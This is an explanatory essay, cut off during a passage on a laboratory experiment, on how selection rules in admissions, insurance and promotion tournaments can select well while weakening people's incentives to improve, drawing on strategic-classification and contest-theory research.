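# Selecting the Best and Motivating Everyone to Improve: How Optimised Selection Rules Can Weaken Incentives

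## Why one rule must both select and motivate

A selection rule is the published method a college, an employer or a funder uses to turn what it knows about a candidate into a score and a decision. The decision maker uses the rule to pick people, and candidates use it to work out where to put their effort. Economists of information have long recognised that assessment does both jobs at once, and *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) starts from this point. The two jobs conflict when the rule that makes the selected group look best gives candidates in general less reason to improve than some other rule would.

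An example with four candidates shows how selecting the best can conflict with motivating everyone. A, B, C and D apply to a college with two places, and if they attended they would achieve outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale of later performance. The college admits C and D, whose average is 3.5, while the average of all four is 2.5. Suppose the college instead admits on the results of a very hard national competition. A and B see no chance of winning, so they stop studying and their outcomes fall to 0. C and D study slightly harder and reach 3.1 and 4.1. The admitted average rises to 3.6, but the overall average falls to 1.8 because A and B lose a total of 3 while C and D gain a total of only 0.2.

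The college would probably record this as progress, since it collects grades only from students who enrol. The model of admissions in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation, because the decision maker never observes the outcomes of the people it rejects. The four numbers here are invented and show only that the two averages can move in opposite directions. Vo and colleagues show, in a linear model, that the rule that maximises the admitted average can discourage improvement. A college that cares only about its own graduates has no direct reason to mind the lower overall average, but a ministry of education does, because A and B will go on to study or work somewhere, knowing less than they would have.

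### Improvement and gaming

Vo and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, and most of the vocabulary comes from it. A college publishes a formula that predicts each applicant's college grade point average (GPA) from two features, high school GPA and the score on the SAT, a standardised admission test in the United States. College GPA is the outcome, which is what the college wants. An applicant's baseline is what her two features would have been if she had not responded to the formula.

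Suppose that high school GPA has a causal effect on college GPA and the SAT score has none. In their simulations, Vo and colleagues centre the two effects on 0.5 and 0, values that earlier researchers inferred from real data. At those values, an applicant who raises her high school GPA from 3.0 to 3.4 can expect a college GPA 0.2 higher, which counts as improvement. Spending the same months drilling for the SAT would be gaming, because it would raise her score under any formula that counts the SAT without changing her college GPA.

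*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response to the rule that causes a positive change in the outcome, and gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome. Telling them apart requires working out what an applicant's outcome would have been if she had changed the features in question. The distinction does not depend on honesty. Drilling for a test is allowed and cheating on it is not, but both are gaming because they raise the score without raising the outcome.

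We also can't tell from an activity's name whether it makes a student better prepared. A college that relies heavily on the SAT will get higher SAT scores, but Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, point out that students may achieve them by understanding the core material better, taking preparation lessons or cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguished seven kinds of test preparation, ranging from more effective work to coaching and cheating. Advocates of high-stakes testing hope for only three of these (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder). Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, adds the example of an applicant who changes schools to get a better class rank. The move improves her rank just as studying more would have, but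 leaves her no better prepared for college.

Some responses are worse than gaming because they make the outcome worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that such a score may lead families to avoid help they need because they fear being labelled high-risk.

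The college cannot use one instrument to choose applicants and another to encourage them to study, because it cannot watch them work. It sees only their features, and the same test score may come from study or from tricks, so any reward for effort has to depend on the score. Keeping the formula secret does not help for long, because people can infer much of it from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan also object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Using only features that nobody can change would end gaming, but it would also remove any reason to study for the sake of admission. A decision maker who wants candidates to improve therefore needs a rule that candidates can both know and influence, and has to accept that some of that influence will be gaming.

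### Goodhart's law

Writers on gaming usually cite Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Manheim, 2020, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*).

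*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, can destroy the statistical relationship between the two, although both versions of the law sound like a single law.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks favourable noise. The people chosen then do worse, on average, than their scores suggested.
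- Extremal: selection reaches values of the proxy so far from the usual ones that the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge pushed past the speeds it can measure is a physical example.
- Causal: the decision maker intervenes, and the intervention changes the relationship. If a teacher trains a class in general test-taking skills, two tests whose scores used to go together may do so less closely afterwards.
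- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, act on the proxy because they know that the decision maker is using it.

Only the adversarial variant requires the people measured to respond, but their response can trigger any of the other three. Applicants can add noise to a score, push scores into a range where they no longer mean what they did, or change a cause of the score that is unrelated to the goal. A published admission rule is therefore open to all four variants. The closest match Manheim and Garrabrant describe is what they call the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

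The regressional and extremal variants can occur without anyone responding to the selection rule. Manheim observes that a student who takes easier classes will, other things equal, have higher grades, so a college that selects on grades may end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no student has changed their behaviour. Incentives did not cause that error, so redesigning them would not correct it.

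Goodhart's law also doesn't explain much of what went wrong with the four candidates. After the switch to the national competition, C and D still have the two highest outcomes and the competition still picks them out, so it still works well as a measure. The loss came from A and B, who stopped learning. A decision maker could therefore confirm that a score still predicts outcomes and miss the damage. Conversely, Manheim and Garrabrant note that the class trained in test-taking need not be worse off overall, although its scores have become less informative.

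### From resisting gaming to asking for improvement

In computer science, strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a published classifier, a rule that accepts some of them and rejects others. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model, and it too begins with school admission. The number of books in the parents' home is highly correlated with success at school. But if a school admitted students based on this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books before applying.

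Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who has seen it, may alter his features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance. He makes the change if the cheapest acceptable set of features costs him less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of decisions that match the correct classification of people's original features. For one broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that give Jury close to the best possible accuracy. In tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

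In this game, people cannot improve because the correct answer is determined by their original features. A student who has since learned the material therefore counts the same as one whose parents bought books. Kleinberg and Raghavan dropped that assumption and asked which rules lead people to put their effort where the evaluator wants it. Haghtalab and colleagues then aimed to maximise the average true quality of the whole population after everyone has responded. Podimata's 2025 survey lists improvement and causality as one of the field's three main perspectives, alongside fairness and robustness against gaming.

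If candidates meet a standard in the easiest way available, and gaming it is easier than honest effort, then no single pass-or-fail decision will produce improvement without outside help such as a subsidy. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) describes this as the fundamental challenge of the field. The problem depends on gaming being easier, which is not always the case. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant that a review platform ranks on both ratings and customer visits. The owner can pay for fake reviews and pay separately for fake visits, but better food raises both numbers at once. When the rule uses both features, improving the food may therefore cost less than faking them.

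The designer also has to know which features cause the outcome, and often does not. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes learning this from how candidates respond to the rule, including their attempts to game it. If many candidates raise a feature and their outcomes do not improve, the feature was not a cause.

### Three questions inside the word "harm"

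When people complain that a selection rule does harm, they may mean that it picks the wrong candidates, leaves candidates less reason to improve, or rejects someone unfairly. The example of the four applicants helps distinguish these complaints. The table adds two rules to those already described. Under one, the college counts books at home, and B's parents buy enough to lift B's score above C's. Under the other, it counts coursework, which only B has both the means and the wish to improve.

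| Rule | Outcomes of A, B, C, D | Admitted | Admitted average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 | C, D | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| National competition | 0, 0, 3.1, 4.1 | C, D | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Books at home | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, D | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Coursework | 1, 3.2, 3, 4 | B, D | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Counting books makes selection worse because the college admits B instead of C. The average among admitted students drops by half a point, though nobody has learned any less. Hardt and colleagues set out to prevent this loss. The competition does not harm selection, but it reduces improvement. Haghtalab and colleagues would count all of that loss because their objective is the average over everyone, but an accuracy check would not detect it.

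The book rule treats C unfairly, because a score that predicted outcomes correctly would have let C in. More generally, Vo and colleagues find that the rule which maximises the admitted average usually weights features differently from their true effects on the outcome. It therefore mispredicts how applicants would do, and some of them lose chances they would have had under accurate predictions.

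B's position under the competition is harder to judge. The college correctly rejects B at an outcome of 0, but under the coursework rule B would have reached 3.2 and earned a place. Vo and colleagues say a regulator might want to prevent the rejection of people who could have been chosen with proper incentives. It is less clear that B has been wronged in the way C was, because there are only two places, and admitting B under the coursework rule means rejecting C, who has done no worse than before.

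The college would have trouble noticing the problem. Its admitted students average 3.6 under both the competition and the coursework rule, while the averages for all applicants differ by one point. To tell the two rules apart, the college would need to know how the applicants it rejected did afterwards.

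## How the weights in a selection rule steer everyone's effort

The weights in a published scoring formula determine which features candidates have an incentive to change. Candidates gain by raising a feature with a positive weight or lowering one with a negative weight, and gain nothing by raising one with zero weight. Vo and colleagues model a decision maker who sets these weights considering only the selected candidates. They also study several colleges competing for the same applicants, but the conflict between selecting and motivating arises even with a single college.

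### From effort to outcome

Let B be the list of a candidate's baseline features, X the features the college sees, and a the effort she puts into each activity open to her. A table of numbers E, the effort conversion matrix, gives the change in each feature for one unit of each kind of effort. Then

X = B + Ea.

In the simulation that Vo and colleagues ran, one unit of effort on the SAT adds 10 points to the SAT score, and one unit of effort on schoolwork adds 1 to high school GPA. The candidate's outcome is

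Y = X·θ* + O.

The dot means that we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Each causal weight in the list θ* is the amount by which the outcome rises when that feature rises by one unit and nothing else changes. O covers everything else that affects the outcome, and the college cannot observe it. A student's social background may affect both her baseline features and O, so the two can be correlated, and a feature can then help predict the outcome without causing it.

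The college publishes its own weights θ, which need not equal θ*, and scores each candidate at X·θ. A candidate values each point of score at γ. Effort costs her half the sum of its squares, so every extra unit costs more than the one before. She chooses a to make the following as large as possible:

γ(B + Ea)·θ − ½‖a‖².

With a single activity the answer is easy to find. If a unit of effort raises the feature by e, a little more effort brings her γeθ per unit and costs her a per unit. She stops where these are equal, at a = γeθ. The same reasoning for several activities gives

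a = γEᵀθ,

where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. Her baseline has dropped out of the answer. Since Vo and colleagues also assume that all candidates share the same E and γ, the strongest and the weakest applicant respond to a given rule with exactly the same effort.

That effort moves her features by γEEᵀθ and her outcome by γθ·EEᵀθ*. The matrix E appears twice because it affects both which activities she finds worth doing and how far they move her features.

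### Why selection creates a conflict

The college wants the highest average outcome among the candidates it selects. That average combines baseline performance, which is what the selected candidates would have achieved without responding to the rule, and improvement, which is what their response adds. The weights affect baseline performance by changing who gets in and improvement by changing what everyone works on. If the college took all applicants, baseline performance would be the same under any weights, so the college could choose them with only improvement in mind.

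Vo and colleagues assume that baseline performance is a linear function of the weights, α·θ plus a constant. An entry of α is positive if a larger weight on that feature brings in candidates with better baseline outcomes. The selected average is then

α·θ + γθ·EEᵀθ* + constant = (α + γEEᵀθ*)·θ + constant.

This would grow without limit if the college could keep scaling up its weights, so the model caps the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 1. For a given length, the sum is largest when θ points in the same direction as the list it multiplies. The optimal weights are therefore

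θ = (α + γEEᵀθ*) / ‖α + γEEᵀθ*‖.

A college interested only in baseline performance would choose weights along α, and one interested only in improvement would choose weights along γEEᵀθ*. The optimal rule lies between them. If the two vectors point in the same direction, the rule that selects the strongest candidates also gets the most improvement from them.

More surprisingly, the college still ends up with the best rule for improvement if α points in exactly the opposite direction but is the shorter of the two. It then takes candidates with worse baselines because their extra improvement more than compensates. If α is instead the longer, the optimal rule is the exact reverse of the best rule for improvement. Vo and colleagues single out this case as one in which a college picks the best candidates and discourages them from improving.

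The two lists will usually be at some other angle. Writing v for γEEᵀθ*, improvement under the optimal rule is v·(α + v) divided by a positive number. Candidates therefore end up worse than if they had ignored the rule whenever α·v is below −‖v‖². If α and v disagree less strongly than this, the rule still improves candidates, but by less than the college could have achieved.

### A feature that signals weakness and repairs it

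Remedial tuition can produce a disagreement that strong. Suppose a college sees each applicant's exam score and how much remedial tuition she has had, both on standardised scales. Students who need tuition tend to be less well prepared in ways the exam does not capture, so a tuition record is a bad sign even though the tuition itself helps.

Let α = (1, −1.5) and γEEᵀθ* = (0.2, 0.5), listing the exam first and tuition second. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let one unit of effort move one feature by one unit. The causal weights are then also 0.2 for the exam and 0.5 for tuition, and each candidate changes each feature by its published weight.

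Adding the two lists gives (1.2, −1.0). Dividing by its length, 1.562, gives the optimal weights of 0.768 on the exam and −0.640 on tuition. Every candidate raises her exam score by 0.768 and cuts her tuition by 0.640. The exam work adds 0.2 × 0.768 = 0.154 to her outcome and the cut in tuition subtracts 0.5 × 0.640 = 0.320, so she ends up 0.166 worse than if the college had published no rule. The table compares this rule with three others, leaving out the constant.

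| Rule | Exam weight | Tuition weight | Baseline performance | Improvement | Selected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the college | 0.768 | −0.640 | 1.728 | −0.166 | 1.562 |
| Best for baseline performance | 0.555 | −0.832 | 1.803 | −0.305 | 1.498 |
| Exam only | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.200 |
| Best for improvement | 0.371 | 0.928 | −1.021 | 0.539 | −0.483 |

Under the rule that is best for improvement, every candidate would gain 0.539. The difference of 0.705 applies to all applicants, including those the college turns away, because they all respond in the same way. The college limits the damage somewhat by penalising tuition less than a college concerned only with baselines would, and accepts slightly weaker baselines as a result. But it has good reason not to go much further, since the rule that is best for improvement would fill its places with its least prepared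 applicants.

The exam-only rule is an interesting middle case. Compared with the optimal rule, it costs the college 0.362 per selected candidate and leaves every applicant 0.366 better off. If the college admits half its applicants, the total gain to applicants is about twice the total loss in its selected average. (The two totals overlap, because the admitted students' own improvement counts in both.)

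Keeping the other numbers fixed, the optimal tuition weight turns negative once tuition's entry in α falls below −0.5. Total improvement turns negative only below about −0.98, because candidates also work harder for the exam. At −0.75, students avoid tuition but still end up 0.094 better off than with no rule. The value of −1.5 is well into the harmful range. If the baselines and O are jointly normal, the two baselines are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the college takes the top half, a feature's entry in α is about 0.8 times the sum of its causal weight and its covariance with O. Tuition then gets −1.5 only if that covariance is about −2.4. A student with one more unit of tuition than another must, on average, be weaker in unobserved ways by nearly five times the benefit of the extra unit.

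### Candidates whose chances fall

The same rule can deny particular people a place. Suppose two applicants have equal exam scores, but one has had one more unit of tuition. The optimal weights put her 0.640 behind the other applicant, whereas the causal weights would put her 0.5 ahead. If only one place is left for the two of them, the choice of weights determines who gets it.

Vo and colleagues call such losses unjust because the optimal weights mispredict outcomes. The weights do mispredict the effects of changes, and would give even the wrong sign for the effect of extra tuition on a student. But the argument is less convincing for a comparison between two students, because the causal weights leave out O. In the example, the student with more tuition probably has a lower O, and the best forecast from both features would place her well below the other applicant. If the college ranked people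 by causal weights and treated the result as a forecast, it would be making a different mistake. Calling her rejection unjust requires a further reason, such as the view that a college should not count an applicant's effort to catch up as evidence against her.

Vo and colleagues also compare each candidate's chance of admission under the causal weights with her chance under the optimal weights, and prove an upper bound on the probability that a randomly chosen candidate loses more than a given amount. Large losses are rare when the two sets of weights are close, when candidates' baselines differ little, and when the chance of admission changes gradually with the score. The bound is also tighter if the optimal weights induce effort that raises everyone's score.

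For example, suppose that the score changes from switching weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, that the extra effort adds 0.1 to every score, and that one more point of score raises the chance of admission by at most 40 percentage points. Then the chance of admission can fall by more than 20 percentage points for at most 11.5 per cent of candidates.

The conditions for this result are narrow. The baselines must be normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread. α must also lie along the same line as γEEᵀθ*, in the arrangement where the optimal rule already maximises improvement. The bound therefore does not cover the tuition example, where we would most want reassurance. It also does not cover a strict cut-off, where a candidate's chance jumps from 0 to 1. Finally, it treats the chance of admission as a fixed function of the score. If a college has a fixed number of places, an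 extra 0.1 on everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody's chance of admission improves.

### Prediction against improvement without selection

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) found a related conflict in a setting without selection, where a decision maker gives everyone a score, as a car insurer does when it sets premiums. She may want to predict outcomes accurately, encourage better outcomes, or recover the true causal weights. If some causes of the outcome are hidden, a rule that is good for one of these aims can be bad for the others.

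In the example, the insurer can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively the customer drives. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents, each by one unit. Minivan drivers tend to be cautious parents, so driving a minivan indicates safety but doesn't cause it. Customers can buy a car, which raises their defensive driving by two units because they want to protect it. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which gets them the licence but lowers their defensive driving by two units because it turns them into thrill-seekers.

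If the insurer rewards only car ownership, with a weight of 1, safety improves by 2. Rewarding only minivans with the same weight changes nothing, since neither action leads to a minivan. Rewarding only the licence reduces safety by 1, because the gain of 1 from the licence comes with a loss of 2 in defensive driving. This happens even though the licence is the only visible feature that prevents accidents. The weights that lead to the safest driving are proportional to 2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for the licence, so the licence counts against a customer.

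Tuition is the reverse case, because a college that wants to encourage improvement should reward it despite what it signals. An insurer with the same aim should penalise the licence despite what it does. Both need to know what people will do to obtain the feature and what else changes when they do it.

Shavit and colleagues show that, when people's responses to a prediction rule are uncorrelated with their original features, the rule's error has two parts. The first is the error in predicting the outcomes people would have had anyway, which the decision maker reduces by rewarding features that correlate with good outcomes. The second is the error in predicting how people's responses will change their outcomes, which she reduces by weighting features according to their true effects. The second error matters more when people respond more to the rule. A college that fitted its formula to students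 who didn't know about it would give tuition a negative weight, and the formula would mispredict once applicants started avoiding tuition because of it.

An insurer can find the outcome-maximising weights without knowing anything about motorcycles or defensive driving. Shavit and colleagues propose that it first publish a rule with all weights at zero, then a separate rule for each visible feature, and compare average outcomes. With three features, this takes four rounds, or one round with four groups of customers. The insurer must see the outcomes of everyone who faced each rule, which it can do through its customers' claims, but a selective college could not use the method because it lacks this information.

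Shavit and colleagues also state that the causal weights serve all three aims at once if the decision maker can see every feature that matters, but under their own formula this is not true in general. In that case, the weights that maximise outcomes are proportional to EEᵀθ*, in the notation used above, and these usually differ from θ* when some features are easier to move than others. Suppose two features have causal weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and a unit of effort moves the first by 2 and the second by 1. With γ at 1, publishing the causal weights raises outcomes by 2.08. Weights of the same length in the ratio 3 to 1 raise them by 2.53, because they lead people to put more effort into the feature where it improves outcomes more.

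The same reasoning limits the harm that selection can do in the model of Vo and colleagues. If O is unrelated to the baseline features, a college with a fixed number of places picks the strongest candidates by using the causal weights. Improvement under those weights is γ times a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the optimal rule departs from the causal weights only to gain more improvement. Selection can therefore make a college accept less improvement than it could have had, even when nothing relevant is hidden. But candidates can end up worse than if they had ignored the rule, as with tuition, only if some feature signals a weakness that the college cannot see.

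### The size of the gain in simulation

Vo and colleagues tested the optimal weights on simulated applicants. Disadvantaged students had average baselines of 800 on the SAT and 1.8 in high school GPA, compared with 1000 and 2.2 for advantaged students. The hidden factor O added an average of 0.5 to college GPA for disadvantaged students and 1.5 for advantaged students. The college admitted the top half of applicants by score and aimed to maximise their average college GPA.

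That average was 2.530 with the optimal weights and 2.511 with either the causal weights or weights from an ordinary regression on the admitted students. Each figure has a standard error of 0.006. The college therefore gained 0.019 of a grade point, or about 0.8 per cent, by using the optimal weights instead of the causal ones. If the runs were independent, that gain is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real but tiny.

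The causal weights here put everything on high school GPA, which also produces the most improvement possible for weights of that length. Apart from errors in estimating the weights, the optimal rule can produce at most the same improvement, so its 0.019 gain must have come from admitting students with better baselines. In a separate plot, Vo and colleagues compared improvement and students' baselines under many different weights and found none that maximised both. The table of totals does not show how much improvement, if any, the college gave up.

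The simulated applicants have no feature like tuition, which signals a weaker student but improves the outcome. High school GPA both signals a strong student and causes a better outcome, so a college would have to put a negative weight on grades to make anyone worse off. The applicants also respond as the model assumes, because the simulation computes their effort from the model's formula. The exercise therefore confirms that the optimal weights have the effects derived in the model, and that a college has little to gain from them in this one setting. It cannot show whether real applicants behave this way or how large the conflict is in any actual admissions system.

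### Linear effects and bounded weights

Vo and colleagues plotted baseline performance against the weights and found that the relationship is not fully linear even in their own simulation, though the optimal weights still did best. The linear form is often reasonable for weights of a fixed length, and it is exact in the normal case used above to interpret tuition's entry in α. It fails when the length changes. If a college with a fixed number of places doubles all its weights, every candidate keeps her rank and the same people get in, but the term α·θ doubles.

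They also ran two tests that broke other assumptions. One replaced the linear relation between baseline and final features with an S-shaped curve, and the other let the effect of effort vary randomly between students. The optimal weights generally had a smaller advantage in these tests, but did no worse than the alternatives. Both tests measured the college's own payoff and were not designed to find out what happens to improvement among all applicants when students differ.

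The cap on the length of the weights is harder to defend, partly because it depends on the units of measurement. If the college records the SAT in hundreds of points instead of single points, the same rule needs an SAT weight a hundred times larger, which uses up much more of the length the cap allows. A college could therefore get different "optimal" rules from the same facts by changing its units.

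The cap is necessary only because candidates in the model care about the score itself. If a college doubles every weight, nobody's rank changes, but in the model everyone works twice as hard. That makes sense when a higher score always brings a larger reward, as with an insurance discount or a scholarship that rises with marks. It makes less sense for admission, where a student either gets a place or doesn't, and doubling everyone's points doesn't change who gets in.

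### When candidates do not all respond alike

Vo and colleagues say that they assume equal effort to simplify the analysis and that this assumption may miss important differences between individuals. They expect the conflict between selecting and motivating to persist in a more complex setting. In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have relaxed several parts of the assumption, though mostly while studying other questions.

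Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, study two groups of candidates for whom the same changes take different amounts of effort. The groups may also have different ideas of what the selection rule rewards, because members of each group work it out from the results of their own group's earlier candidates. An outside body, such as a regulator, names the features it wants people to improve, and the decision maker has to limit the gap between the two groups' incentives. On the standard Adult dataset, the researchers found that this limit hurt the decision maker most when existing differences between the groups coincided with the features the outside body cares about. They also cite an earlier result that a decision maker's optimal policy can worsen true outcomes when groups differ in certain ways. In *Causal Strategic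 Learning with Competitive Selection*, by contrast, a rule changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, so it cannot help one group and harm another.

Few candidates know every weight in a formula. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that candidates see the whole rule, and also let their costs differ. They show that a simplified explanation can mislead candidates into changes that cost them more than they gain. Recommending one specific action and stating the score it would bring avoids this, because a candidate can compare the gain with her own cost and ignore bad advice. But the paper judges harm by the candidate's own payoff, meaning her score less her cost. Under the optimal rule in the tuition example, a candidate who gives up 0.640 units of tuition gains 0.410 in score at a cost of 0.205. Advising her to do so would count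 as harmless, even though her outcome would fall by 0.320.

Money also matters, as does how a college combines scores after it has fixed the weights. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who differ in ability and wealth, prepare for a mathematics and a verbal test, and may pay to retake both. Some colleges use the scores from a student's best single sitting. Others use superscoring, which combines the student's best mathematics and best verbal scores, even if they come from different days.

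Superscoring makes a bad first day matter less, because a student keeps any good section score and can try again for the other. Ling and colleagues prove that, when the cost of effort is linear, students never prepare harder for the first sitting under superscoring than under the single-sitting rule, and generally prepare less. A student who gets lucky in mathematics can then put all her remaining effort into the verbal section, whereas under the single-sitting rule she would have to keep working on both.

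Scores can rise at the same time, because superscoring lets students benefit from good luck in each section separately. Suppose luck moves each section score by a standard deviation of 30 points, and a college averages the section scores of a student who learns nothing between two sittings. She can expect to gain about 12 points if the college counts her better sitting, and about 17 if it superscores. Ling and colleagues conclude that total effort also falls if this automatic boost is larger than the score students lose by preparing less. The benefit goes mainly to students who can afford a second sitting.

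The college in this model wants to admit the students with the greatest underlying ability, which it takes as fixed. It has a reason to dislike superscoring, because luck makes the scores a poorer guide to ability. Its objective does not include the lost study time. As in the model with weights, students respond to a detail of the formula that the college chose for selection, and the effect on what they learn is a by-product.

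A yes-or-no decision changes the pattern of effort most. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule that accepts everyone whose score reaches a bar in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. Candidates can raise each feature at a constant cost per unit, and acceptance has a fixed value to them. Those below the bar make an effort only if that value outweighs the lowest cost of reaching it, so only candidates in a band just below the bar try to improve. They put all their effort into the one feature that raises their score most per unit of cost, and they stop once they reach the bar.

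Suppose that acceptance is worth 6 units of effort to every candidate, and that each unit raises a candidate's score by half a point. Nobody will then work to gain more than 3 points. If the passing score is 10, a candidate at 8 moves up by 2 and one at 7 moves up by 3. Candidates at 5 and 12 do nothing, since the first would need 5 points and the second already passes.

Shrivastava and colleagues do not allow negative weights, and they assume that raising any feature never lowers a candidate's chance of a good outcome. Unlike the tuition rule, their rule therefore cannot discourage people from doing something useful, so any loss of improvement must come from candidates who make no effort. In Vo and colleagues' model, candidates can work on the wrong things, but those at 5, 7, 8 and 12 would all make the same effort, so the model cannot show the weakest of them giving up.

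## Why weak candidates give up and strong ones ease off

Effort is a burden, so a candidate can reasonably give up when more work would hardly change her chance of a place. In a contest, candidates put in effort to win a limited number of prizes, so the value of an extra hour's work depends on their rivals. Candidates who see little chance of winning may cut their effort (discouragement), and strong candidates who expect to win anyway may cut theirs (complacency). A decision maker can cause both by choosing who competes against whom, even without changing the weights in a formula.

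### A contest decided by shares of effort

*Incentives vs. Selection in Promotion Tournaments* (Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2011) uses a Tullock contest, in which each candidate's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. It is like a raffle in which every unit of effort earns one ticket.

Suppose that two candidates compete for a prize worth P. The strong one puts in effort x at a cost of s per unit, and the weak one puts in y at a higher cost of w per unit. The strong candidate chooses x to make

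P·x/(x + y) − sx

as large as possible. One more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so she stops when Py/(x + y)² = s. By the same reasoning, the weak candidate stops when Px/(x + y)² = w. Dividing one condition by the other gives sx = wy, which means that both spend the same amount, although the strong candidate gets more effort for it. Putting this back into the two conditions gives

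x = wP/(s + w)², y = sP/(s + w)², x + y = P/(s + w).

The strong candidate wins with probability w/(s + w).

Discouragement and complacency both come from how each candidate responds to the other. If the weak candidate's effort is y, the strong candidate's best reply is √(Py/s) − y, which rises with y up to P/4s and then falls. The weak candidate's effort is always below P/4s, so the strong candidate does less when the weak one does less. The weak candidate's best reply starts to fall once the strong candidate's effort passes P/4w. Because the strong candidate's effort is always above that level, any increase in it leads the weak candidate to do less.

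### The same four people in different pairs

In an example with two contests, each with a prize of 100, two strong candidates have a unit cost of 1 and two weak ones have a unit cost of 2.5. The decision maker can either match the strong candidates against each other and the weak ones against each other, or match each strong candidate against a weak one.

| Pairing | Effort of each strong candidate | Effort of each weak candidate | Total effort | Strong winners, on average |
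|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like against like | 25.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 | 1.00 |
| Strong against weak | 20.4 | 8.2 | 57.1 | 1.43 |

Matching like against like always produces one strong winner and one weak one, because two strong candidates compete for a single prize and only one can win it. Matching strong against weak selects better but gets less effort from the same people for the same prize money.

Both types cut their effort by 18 per cent, but the strong candidates were doing more to begin with, so they account for 9.2 of the 12.9 units lost. If the weak candidates' unit cost were 10 instead of 2.5, total effort would be 55 when candidates face equals and only 18 when strong candidates face weak ones. Each strong candidate would do a third of what she does against an equal and still win 91 per cent of the time. Each weak candidate would put in less than one unit. Weak candidates never stop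 entirely in this model, because a candidate whose rival has very few tickets can always gain by buying a few more, and a candidate whose rival has many still gains something from her first.

The loss of effort matters only if the effort is useful. Höchtl and colleagues assume that each unit of effort produces a unit of output, so all effort in their model counts as improvement. If candidates were using that effort to game the selection process, a decision maker might prefer less of it.

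Larger prizes can also restore the lost effort without making selection less accurate. All efforts are proportional to the prize, so raising each prize from 100 to 122.5 would bring total effort under mixed pairing back to 70 and leave everyone's chance of winning unchanged. A firm can do this by paying for a larger rise, but a college can't easily make a place more valuable.

### A promotion tournament with two rounds

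Promotion to the top of a firm usually takes more than one step, so Höchtl and colleagues study a tournament with a first round and a final. Two strong and two weak workers compete in pairs, the two winners meet, and only the winner of the final gets the prize. The workers know one another's abilities, while the employer has a rough idea of them. She can separate the two types in the first round or mix them. (Schools that group pupils by ability face a similar choice, though grouping also changes how they teach.)

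How hard people work in the first round depends on what a place in the final is worth to them. Net of her effort cost, a worker expects to gain P/4 from a final against an equal. When a strong worker meets a weak one, the strong worker expects w²P/(s + w)² and the weak one expects s²P/(s + w)². With a prize of P = 240 and costs of s = 1 and w = 2.5, a place in the final is worth 60 against an equal, 122 to a strong worker facing a weak one, and only 20 to that weak worker.

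If the employer separates the types in the first round, the final always has one strong and one weak worker. The two strong workers compete for a place in the final worth 122 to them and put in about 30 units of effort each, while the two weak workers put in about 2 each. If the employer mixes the types, a strong worker has an easy opponent in the first round and will probably meet the other strong worker in the final, which lowers the value of getting there to about 68. Together, these changes cut a strong worker's first-round effort to about 7 units. The final makes up much of the loss, because two strong workers usually meet in it and work hard. Over both rounds, expected effort is 133 with separation and 124 with mixing, and a strong worker gets the top job 71 per cent of the time with separation and 92 per cent with mixing.

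Höchtl and colleagues prove that the two differences always go in these directions when the weak workers have higher costs. The differences are largest when the gap in ability is moderate. If the weak workers are nearly as good as the strong ones, the pairing hardly matters. If they have no real chance of winning, the two strong workers do all the work and one of them wins, so the pairing determines only whether those two meet in the first round or the final.

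### The tournament in the laboratory

To test this, Höchtl and colleagues recruited 160 students at the University of Innsbruck and had each play one version of the tournament 30 times, with new opponents drawn at random each round. Players bought balls that went into an urn, and whoever owned the ball drawn advanced. The prize was 240 Taler, an experimental currency worth one euro per 200 Taler. Strong players paid 1 Taler per ball. Weak players paid 1.5 in the sessions with small differences in ability and 2.5 in those with large ones.

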